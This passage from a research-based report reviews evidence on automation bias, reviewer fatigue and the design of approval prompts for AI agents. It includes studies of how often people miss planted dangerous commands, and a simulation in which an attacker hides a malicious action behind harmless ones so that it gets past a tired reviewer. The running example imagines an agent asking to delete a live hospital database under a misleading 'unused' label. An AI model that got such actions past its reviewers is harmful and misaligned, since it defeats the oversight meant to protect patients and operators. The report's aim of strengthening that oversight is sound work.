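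Airlines have also found ways to use automatic records without exposing individual crews. In many US programmes that analyse routine flight data, managers see only anonymous trends. A gatekeeper, often a pilot from the union, can identify the crew and ask them what happened. The hospital could do the same by giving managers monthly figures without names and letting a safety officer outside the IT department look up individual approvals.

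This protection is consistent with the accountability experiments, because accountability in such research generally means expecting to explain one's decisions to someone, which needn't involve a penalty. The organisation can require a technician to explain a four-second approval to the safety officer without putting the technician's job at risk. The organisation still answers to the patients, pays for the harm and corrects the screen.

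Voluntary reports can't replace automatic records, however. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had reported only about 14 per cent of the events that harmed patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people. Staff often didn't recognise an event as something to report. Similarly, a technician who deletes a database without ever learning that it was live won't know to report the deletion.

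The hospital also can't promise complete confidentiality. If a patient dies, a court or prosecutor may demand the entry with the administrator's staff number on it. Legislators can restrict how courts use such records, as they have for some cockpit recordings, but the patient's family has a strong claim to know what happened. A hospital that wants its staff to trust the record should tell them before they start who can read it, and which of those readers it can't control.

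## Do people notice when automation fails or advises wrongly?

The value of an approval prompt depends on how often people catch the AI's mistakes, and psychologists have measured something close to this since the early 1990s. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh reported the best-known experiment in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants did three computer tasks at once. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, managed an aircraft's fuel, and watched an automatic system that was supposed to deal with engine faults. The system sometimes failed to respond to a fault, and participants had to notice.

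Participants noticed 33 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82 per cent when it alternated between more and less reliable periods. People whose only task was to watch the system noticed nearly all of them. So the failures were easy to see for anyone who was looking, but people looked less when they had other work and the system behaved predictably. The hospital's technician, who answers a reliable agent's prompts between phone calls, is in much the same position as the group that noticed 33 per cent.

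### A better score with more missed failures

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested whether people would have missed the same problems without automation. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, following a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on six.

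Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students still did better overall, as the breakdown shows. The figures for wrong instructions can be calculated from the other rows.

| Events | Correct responses without the aid | Correct responses with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 71.85 | 83.03 |
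| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | about 6 | 2.08 |
| All 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it didn't. (Skitka's text gives their accuracy on the unannounced events as 65 per cent, but the mean implies 59 per cent, and only the lower figure is consistent with the total.) Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

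### Pilots, controllers and radiologists

Professionals make mistakes similar to those of students, who may not care much whether a simulated aircraft flies well. In a simulator experiment, Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a false warning of an engine fire while other instruments showed a normal engine. Every pilot shut the engine down, and most later recalled at least one further sign of fire that had not been there. Shutting down an engine is a cautious response to a possible fire, so the decision alone doesn't count heavily against them. The false memories are more worrying because they suggest that the pilots had not properly checked the other instruments.

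Metzger and Parasuraman (2005, *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*) gave experienced air traffic controllers a tool that warned of aircraft on conflicting courses. The tool helped while it worked, but when it missed a conflict, controllers were less likely to spot the conflict than when they had no tool.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues did a similar experiment with 27 radiologists, which Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, considers the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy at every level of experience, but least among the very experienced. The least experienced radiologists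 gave the right rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The moderately experienced fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent, and the very experienced from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

No real AI makes mistakes on 30 per cent of such images, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The comparison is between good and bad advice, so the drop combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that did include an unaided baseline, and wrong advice pushed accuracy well below it.

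Bad advice from a colleague may mislead people just as easily as bad advice from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate under either label. "Automation bias" may therefore be partly a general tendency to follow advice. If so, a second human opinion could mislead an administrator in the same way as the AI agent's advice.

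Some experts resist wrong advice much better. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25 per cent, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's only 67 times. The change was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38, and the wrong changes made up about 7 per cent of all assessments. The experts must have followed a higher share of the misleading advice, because the 560 assessments include many where the advice was correct or matched the expert's own view. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

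### Doctors using language models

A language model gives reasons with its answer, which could help a reader find its mistakes or make those mistakes more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

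Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and only about 70 per cent of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

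A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to make doctors more selective. Seventy-two doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a coloured traffic light based on ratings by three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light is an automated check that advises the doctor instead of blocking the action. The hospital could put one on its approval screen, but a green light beside a bad deletion might make a mistaken approval more likely.

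Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes by itself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by using a system's own mistakes. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw answers from CORA, a language model that searches and cites medical texts, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right answers into wrong ones.

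When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 65 per cent of the time. Doctors did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain some of the difference. In the hospital, an agent could support its request to delete a live database with a link to the naming guide, which does state that databases ending in "test_copy" are temporary. An administrator who followed the link would find a genuine source that seemed to justify the deletion.

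Doctors did better in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of a medical model called AMIE. General cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of its responses. They usually identified these, and made fewer errors overall with the model than without it. Because the cardiologists reported the fabrications themselves, the 6.5 per cent may leave out any they missed. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain.

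These experiments give rough values for c, the catch rate in the earlier arithmetic on approval prompts. Skitka's students rejected about 35 per cent of wrong instructions, the most experienced radiologists got 45.5 per cent of the misleading cases right, and Chanda's doctors resisted wrong advice 65 per cent of the time. The pilots caught none. A prompt about a €500,000 mistake was still worthwhile at a catch rate of one in ten, and every group except the pilots was well above that. For the €5,000 mistake, a prompt cost €5 and even a perfect reviewer would save only €5, so prompts for minor actions aren't worthwhile however attentive the reviewer is.

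### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest randomised trial of AI in cancer screening found a clear benefit. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women. Half had the usual screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 (Live Science, *'A second set of eyes'*). One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas.

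Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the other. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so the higher detection rate did not bring more false alarms. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), an earlier analysis of the trial found that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers (those found between one screening and the next) in the AI group and 93 in the other. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that AI support didn't leave many more cancers undetected.

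The sensitivity figures make the AI look slightly better than it is. According to ecancer, screening found 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without it. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so many of the 65 additional ones in the AI group were probably tumours that would have surfaced after the two-year follow-up, or never. Finding the slower tumours early may save lives, but finding those that would never have surfaced leads to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure deaths or this overdiagnosis.

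Results from routine screening support the same conclusion. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark, the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and there were fewer false alarms.

### How both results can be true

A team can improve on average and still miss more of the machine's errors, because the average mostly reflects cases in which the machine is right:

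team accuracy = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

Here *r* is the share of cases the machine gets right, *a* is the team's accuracy on those cases, and *b* is its accuracy on the rest. Sánchez describes a small experiment with ten British breast-screening readers that gives a possible value for *b*. The readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI.

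Suppose a radiologist alone finds 71 of every 100 cancers. An AI flags 90 of the 100, and with its help the radiologist finds 85 per cent of the flagged ones and 39 per cent of the other ten, or about 80 in total. The radiologist gains about 13 cancers among those the AI flagged and loses about three among those it missed, so the AI would do net harm only if the lost cancers were about four times as dangerous as the gained ones. That seems unlikely in screening. The storage agent could quite possibly do net harm, because one bad deletion can erase a ward's medication records, while hundreds of well-chosen ones save only some disk space.

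The Swedish trial is therefore compatible with the experiments on wrong advice. Its overall figures show that the radiologists and the AI did well together, but they do not show whether radiologists looked less carefully when they saw a low score.

People also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 50 doctors in which those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult written cases and those without it scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. A newer trial cited in *AI Consilium* (2026) found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but the doctors working with it still didn't clearly outperform the AI alone. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, describe an earlier experiment in which students acting as navigators followed a collision-avoidance aid 71 per cent of the time, although it was right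 87 per cent of the time. When they followed the aid, ships passed each other at more than twice the distance. Training that only made people more suspicious could make such teams perform worse.

Results may be better in mammography because a radiologist can check a highlighted area by looking at it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. Sánchez suggests this but notes that nobody has tested it directly. If it is right, the approval screen should show facts that the administrator can check in seconds, such as the time of the last write and the ward that made it.

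### Why people miss the errors

Divided attention is the best-supported explanation for why people miss automation failures. In Parasuraman's experiment, people who had only one task missed almost no failures. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't remove it.

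Eye-tracking gives some idea of where people direct their attention. In Metzger and Parasuraman's study, controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who detected it. The ten British readers also moved their eyes differently with the AI, but only when its prompts were wrong. This suggests that a missing prompt can steer a reader away from a tumour, much as a correct prompt steers a reader towards one. Ten readers are too few to settle the matter, and the researchers had chosen images on which the AI made many mistakes.

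Trust is a second possible explanation, but people's reported trust predicts their behaviour poorly. Skitka's students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated it, thinking it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Pharmer and colleagues found only weak correlations between how much people trusted their aid and how often they followed it. Within Skitka's aided group, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions did make fewer errors. Her text interprets this correlation the opposite way, as if the most trusting students erred least, but the negative signs in her table support the first reading. A general belief that a system is fallible may help somewhat, but people still have to work out which requests to doubt.

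People may also feel that monitoring is partly the machine's job. Skitka asked students whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map. Those who agreed more strongly made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But they answered after the flights, and students who had relied on the aid throughout would naturally agree, so the correlation can't show whether the feeling caused the errors.

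The attention and responsibility accounts suggest different remedies. If attention is the problem, the hospital should take the phone away from whoever reviews deletions. If responsibility is the problem, it should make clear that the agent's label "unused" doesn't count as a check. Both are easy enough to do without waiting for researchers to decide between the two accounts.

### Whether "complacency" explains anything

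Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argue in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that "complacency" labels a failure without explaining it. An investigator whose only evidence of complacency is that the technician missed the empty backups is restating the failure and blaming the technician for it.

This criticism is fair to many accident reports, but it is weaker against experiments that measure checking separately from its result. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process. They compared how much information each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis with how much was needed to verify it. People generally checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least. Some people who checked too little still avoided the mistake, so the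 measure of checking is distinct from failure. The hospital can also measure checking directly, by recording whether the administrator opened the database's write history before clicking "allow".

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raise a different objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). Checking a reliable machine only now and then may be rational, and even someone who checks at the best possible rate will sometimes miss a failure.

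A simple calculation shows the force of this. Let *k* be the cost of one check of the nightly backup, *λ* the chance per day that the backup stops working, and *h* the expected cost of each day without one. Someone who checks every *T* days spends *k*/*T* a day on checking. A failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 days on average, which costs *λhT*/2 a day. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(2*k* / *λh*)

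If a check costs €2.50, the backup fails once in 1,000 days and each day without it costs €200, the technician should check it every five days. On average, a failure would then go unnoticed for two and a half days, through no fault of the technician. If the backup failed only once in 100,000 days, the technician should check it every 50 days.

So infrequent checking doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is complacent, because that depends on how often the reviewer ought to have looked. A technician whose best interval is 50 days but who hasn't opened the log for a year is still neglecting it. The best interval also depends on whose costs are counted. If a failure would cost patients €200 a day but the technician feels only €2 of it, the best interval is five days for the hospital and 50 for the technician. The technician may therefore be acting rationally while patients are badly protected,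 which is a reason for managers to set the checking rate themselves and allow time for it.

The objection is weaker for commission errors. Skitka's students had a tracking task to keep up, but they could read their gauges at a glance and knew that the gauges were always right. They still followed about two-thirds of the instructions that the gauges contradicted.

### Rare failures and evidence from real work

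Machines fail much more often in these experiments than in most real work. Skitka's aid was wrong on 12 of 100 events, Dratsch's simulated AI was wrong on 12 of 40 images, and the altered ChatGPT recommendations were wrong in three of six cases. Researchers need frequent failures because they would otherwise have to test people for months to see any.

It's hard to tell which way this distorts the results. Meeting an error every few minutes should make people more alert, so reviewers who see one a year may do worse than the participants did. But participants know that nobody will die, and an administrator about to delete a real database might take more care. Sessions of an hour or two also can't show how years of working with a reliable machine change someone's habits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task,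 the interface and how accountable people are, so one catch rate is unlikely to fit every workplace.

Hundreds of US hospitals used a program called the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent study of 38,455 hospital stays, which Sánchez summarises, later found that the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Hospitals had used it routinely without recognising how poor it was. A doctor sees one alert at a time and has no easy way to notice a missing one, so even attentive staff may fail to detect a bad system unless someone collects and counts the outcomes.

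To measure over-reliance in real work, an organisation would need to record what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer, what the AI proposed, what the person finally decided, and what proved correct. It could also hide the AI's answer in a small random share of cases where the delay would do no harm, to see how people do without it. Breast-screening programmes could review their interval cancers to check whether radiologists missed visible tumours more often when the AI had given a low score than when they saw no score.

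The hospital would have trouble measuring its own catch rate from real errors alone, because estimating it to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 bad requests. If one request in 1,000 is bad and technicians answer 30 a day on 250 days a year, collecting that many would take about 13 years. With one planted error in every 100 requests, it would take about 16 months. Planted errors would still be ten times as common as real ones, which might keep technicians more alert than usual, so the hospital should treat the result as an upper estimate.

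## Do repeated approval prompts hold people's attention?

The largest published test of approval prompts covered 1,053 coding sessions. Anthropic hired testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

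The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Anthropic also published how often only one of the two stopped a command, and the remaining figures are calculated by subtraction.

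| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it missed. A person who reviews what auto mode lets through may therefore add very little. In the earlier example, one deletion in 1,000 is wrong and costs the hospital €500,000. If the technician catches 13.6 per cent of the wrong deletions, each prompt saves €68 on average and takes €5 of the technician's time. If auto mode has already blocked 89 per cent of the wrong deletions and the technician catches 5 per cent of the rest, each prompt saves only about €3. That estimate rests on just six cases and could easily be twice as high, so the second review might or might not pay for itself.

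### How far the result carries

The catch rate was probably lower because the testers had no project of their own to protect, and because a command that would wipe a real server may seem harmless on a machine that exists only for a study. But the testers also knew they were under evaluation, and the command was clearly dangerous, which should have raised the rate. The danger would be harder to spot in a request to delete a live database that looks like a test copy.

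One planted command per tester is enough for a fairly precise group figure, plausibly between about 12 and 16 per cent. It isn't enough to tell whether some testers would catch nearly everything, and the result is weak evidence about an administrator who has looked after the same databases for ten years.

Fatigue may not explain all of the decline over a session. Someone who clicks "allow" without reading reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner than someone who reads each one, so careless testers may have been overrepresented late in the sessions. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when the dangerous command would appear, or how many harmless commands the testers refused or auto mode blocked in this study.

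Anthropic ran the experiment and also sells the product that did better in it. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Cat Wu of Anthropic said a month earlier that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer" and promised to publish the evidence. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the experiment.

The nearest independent evidence comes from a browser game in which players allow or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 of their decisions. Players missed about a third of the threats overall but only 11.7 per cent of the blatantly destructive ones, which are probably the closest to Anthropic's planted command. They knew they were looking for threats, which made up about 34 per cent of the commands. People can evidently recognise a dangerous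 command when they expect one. But players also blocked a harmless command that clears old build files 45 per cent of the time, and only about a fifth of players caught every threat without blocking more than a fifth of the safe commands.

### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's figures from March 2026, and 97 per cent according to those from August. These rates don't show how many bad requests users caught, though people often cite them as evidence of careless clicking. Suppose a technician receives 1,000 prompts, and one is for a bad request. A perfect reviewer would refuse only that one and approve 99.9 per cent. A reviewer who refused 30 harmless requests but allowed the bad one would approve 97 per cent.

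The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans has the same limitation. People send a plan back because they wanted something else, or because they thought of a better way after reading it. This suggests that they read plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step. The rise in approvals between March and August could reflect habit, better agents or a change in who still uses manual approval.

According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62 per cent of users had either bypassed approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may be watching the agent work instead of answering prompts, which could make oversight better or worse, depending on how closely they watch.

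In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. They found that 64 per cent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without reading the request closely. The share was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not reliably different from the 67 per cent among everyone else. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more such approvals than the others for six of the seven types. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either, since 70 per cent of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often did this, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. That gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents.

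*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. A tool that stops prompting after ten approvals in a row could therefore treat a technician's fatigue as satisfaction.

### Drug alerts and browser warnings

Hospitals have had this problem for decades with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Karen Nanji and colleagues examined a sample of overrides and judged about half of them appropriate. Override rates, like approval rates, are therefore a poor measure of carelessness, but the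 overrides not judged appropriate are still a concern.

People seem to respond less to prompts when they are repeated. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, found that doctors' acceptance of reminders fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and fell further when more of the reminders were repeats. However, they found no sign that doctors gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced alert. The number of interruptions at one sitting may therefore matter more than how long a warning has been in use.

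People heed some computer security warnings. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. In both Chrome and Firefox, users clicked through fewer than a quarter of warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites. For warnings about a website's security certificate, the rate was 70 per cent in Chrome and 33 per cent in Firefox. One possible reason for the difference is that Firefox could remember a site the user had already accepted, whereas Chrome showed the warning again.

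Habituation, the fading response to a repeated signal, can begin quickly. In a brain-scan study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015) found that visual processing of a warning dropped sharply on the second viewing. It dropped less when the warning's appearance changed each time. The hospital could vary the appearance of its deletion prompt to get the administrator to look at the screen, but that wouldn't show them whether a ward still uses the database.

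### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Even an alert reviewer tends to miss rare errors, a tendency psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which people searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

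The effect also appears in real work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added mammograms with known cancers to a hospital's normal workload, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers, compared with 12 per cent when they later viewed the same images in a session where half the images showed cancer.

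The main cause seems to be a shift in how much evidence people want before they raise the alarm, rather than a loss of ability to see the target. Some shift is reasonable. Let *p* be the share of requests that are wrong, *F* the cost of refusing a good one and *H* the cost of allowing a bad one. Let *E* be how many times likelier the facts on the screen are for a bad request than for a good one. The reviewer should refuse when

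*E* > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*F* / *H*)

Suppose one deletion request in 1,000 is wrong, a needless refusal costs €50 and a bad deletion costs €500,000. The threshold is then about 0.1, so the hospital wants a refusal unless the facts strongly suggest that the deletion is safe. If the technician finds a needless refusal as unpleasant as a mistaken approval, because either leads to a complaint, the technician's threshold is 999. Suppose the database was written to four minutes ago, which is 200 times likelier if it is live than if it is abandoned. The hospital would want the technician to refuse, but the technician would allow the deletion, even after reading every word on the screen.

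A short authority list reduces the number of prompts, but it doesn't necessarily raise the share of bad requests among them. If the list selects actions for their seriousness, perhaps only one deletion request in 1,000 will be wrong. An automated check that sent the technician only suspicious requests would raise the share of bad ones, which should weaken the prevalence effect. But the technician would never see bad requests that the check misclassified as safe.

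In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback were a partial remedy, helping people keep looking for rare targets afterwards. The hospital could begin a shift with ten practice requests, half of them bad, and tell the technician at once which ones they got wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this with approval prompts for AI agents.

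### Fewer prompts

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to show how extra prompts could make a system less safe. The simulated reviewer's catch rate at prompt number ℓ is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

where *C* is the number of prompts the reviewer can answer before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the twenty-fifth prompt, half of the bad requests at the fiftieth, and a fifth from the sixty-fifth onwards. On a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer saw everything. When the reviewer saw only the riskiest-looking 64 per cent, 42 per cent got through.

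An attacker could exploit this decline by hiding a malicious action behind harmless ones. With a guard that sent most routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40 per cent chance of approval. Turan says these results follow from the assumed curve and calls for a human study to measure the real one. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 per cent even early in a session, which suggests that the curve should start far lower.

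A small experiment with people gives less support to cutting prompts. Yan's participants approved 40 per cent of the agent's seven unrequested actions when they had to answer 18 prompts. A separate group approved 46 per cent when an automated reviewer cut the number of prompts to ten but still sent them all seven unrequested actions. This suggests that cutting the number of prompts isn't enough to make people careful. The session was short, though, and some of the unrequested actions were trivial, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, so the result doesn't refute approval fatigue.

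The best evidence for a short list comes from drug alerts. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Marilyn Paterno and colleagues, 2009) compared a hospital that ranked its alerts by severity with one that presented them all alike. Doctors accepted 29 per cent of the moderately serious alerts at the first hospital and 10 per cent at the second. They accepted 100 and 34 per cent of the most serious alerts, but the first hospital's system didn't let doctors override those, so the 100 per cent reflects enforcement rather than attention. Other differences between the hospitals may also have affected the results.

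### Approving a plan or a batch

An agent could ask for approval of its whole plan instead of each step, which seems promising because users often push back on plans. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in a low-level detail. For example, a technician might sensibly approve "delete unused test databases" without learning that the agent counts "ward7_test_copy" as one of them.

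*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of supervising an agent, using a study of 48 participants working on live websites. The agent took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but participants' ability to stop such actions once they appeared did not improve as much. Reviewing the plan therefore helps prevent problems but can't replace a later check on steps with serious consequences.

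In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the timing of confirmations as a scheduling problem. Asking after every step is tedious, but asking only at the end may let one early error force the user to restart the whole task. They use a model to choose the schedule that takes the least total time, including the time to find, correct and redo a faulty step. This suits work that someone can redo, but a permanent deletion needs confirmation beforehand, even if that slows the task down.

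Researchers have studied batches of similar requests less. A list of 20 databases could help an administrator notice the only one that was written to today, but it could equally lead them to click "allow all". The hospital could reduce that risk by leaving every database unticked and making the administrator select each one individually.

### What the prompt says

Some prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that prompts showing a command but not what it would do to the files contributed to 31 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80, and users often chose it to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

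People can still miss information placed near the prompt. The most-missed threat in Wauters's game was a routine-looking analysis command that secretly sent data to an outside server. The log just above the prompt showed this, but players approved the command 64.7 per cent of the time. Approval prompts should state the action's effect in plain words next to the buttons. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes showing whether the action can be undone, which would help people tell similar-looking requests apart.

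For the hospital, the prompt might read: "Permanently deletes 310 GB. Ward 7 wrote to this database four minutes ago. No separate backup exists." Showing exactly what an action would change may also encourage people to check it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other risky types of action without reading them. But this may be because careful people both inspect changes and read what they approve.

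### Deciding first and forced reflection

Designers can also make people think before they see or accept the AI's answer, a technique known as cognitive forcing. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People had to make their own decision first, wait for the AI's advice, or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. A hospital that lets staff choose their own prompt design may therefore end up with one that protects patients less.

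Deciding before seeing an AI's advice can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. That drawback may be acceptable when the decision is whether to approve an irreversible deletion.

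Forcing people to reflect doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 people, in which three designs that forced people to reflect failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The designs did especially badly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the technique on AI plans, the closest setting to an agent's approval prompt. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The group that identified assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than the "what if" group, but the effect was small (0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1). No version reliably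 reduced over-reliance compared with no reflection. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although they worked less well. The paper's adjusted analysis of accuracy reverses the order of the groups, perhaps because of a labelling mistake, so even this small benefit is uncertain.

A simple warning may help. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people chose job applicants with an AI's help. They checked more when they had read that the system could make errors, but telling them that they were responsible for the decision had no such effect. The study measured only a single session, though, and people could stop noticing a warning about errors over time, as with any other message.

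To have the hospital administrator decide first, the system would show the database's name, owner and last write, and ask whether it is still in use before revealing the agent's label. That might take two minutes, which is practical for three deletions a week but not for 30 prompts a day. The designs that require the most thought therefore work only if the list of actions that need approval is short.

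### How to test a short list

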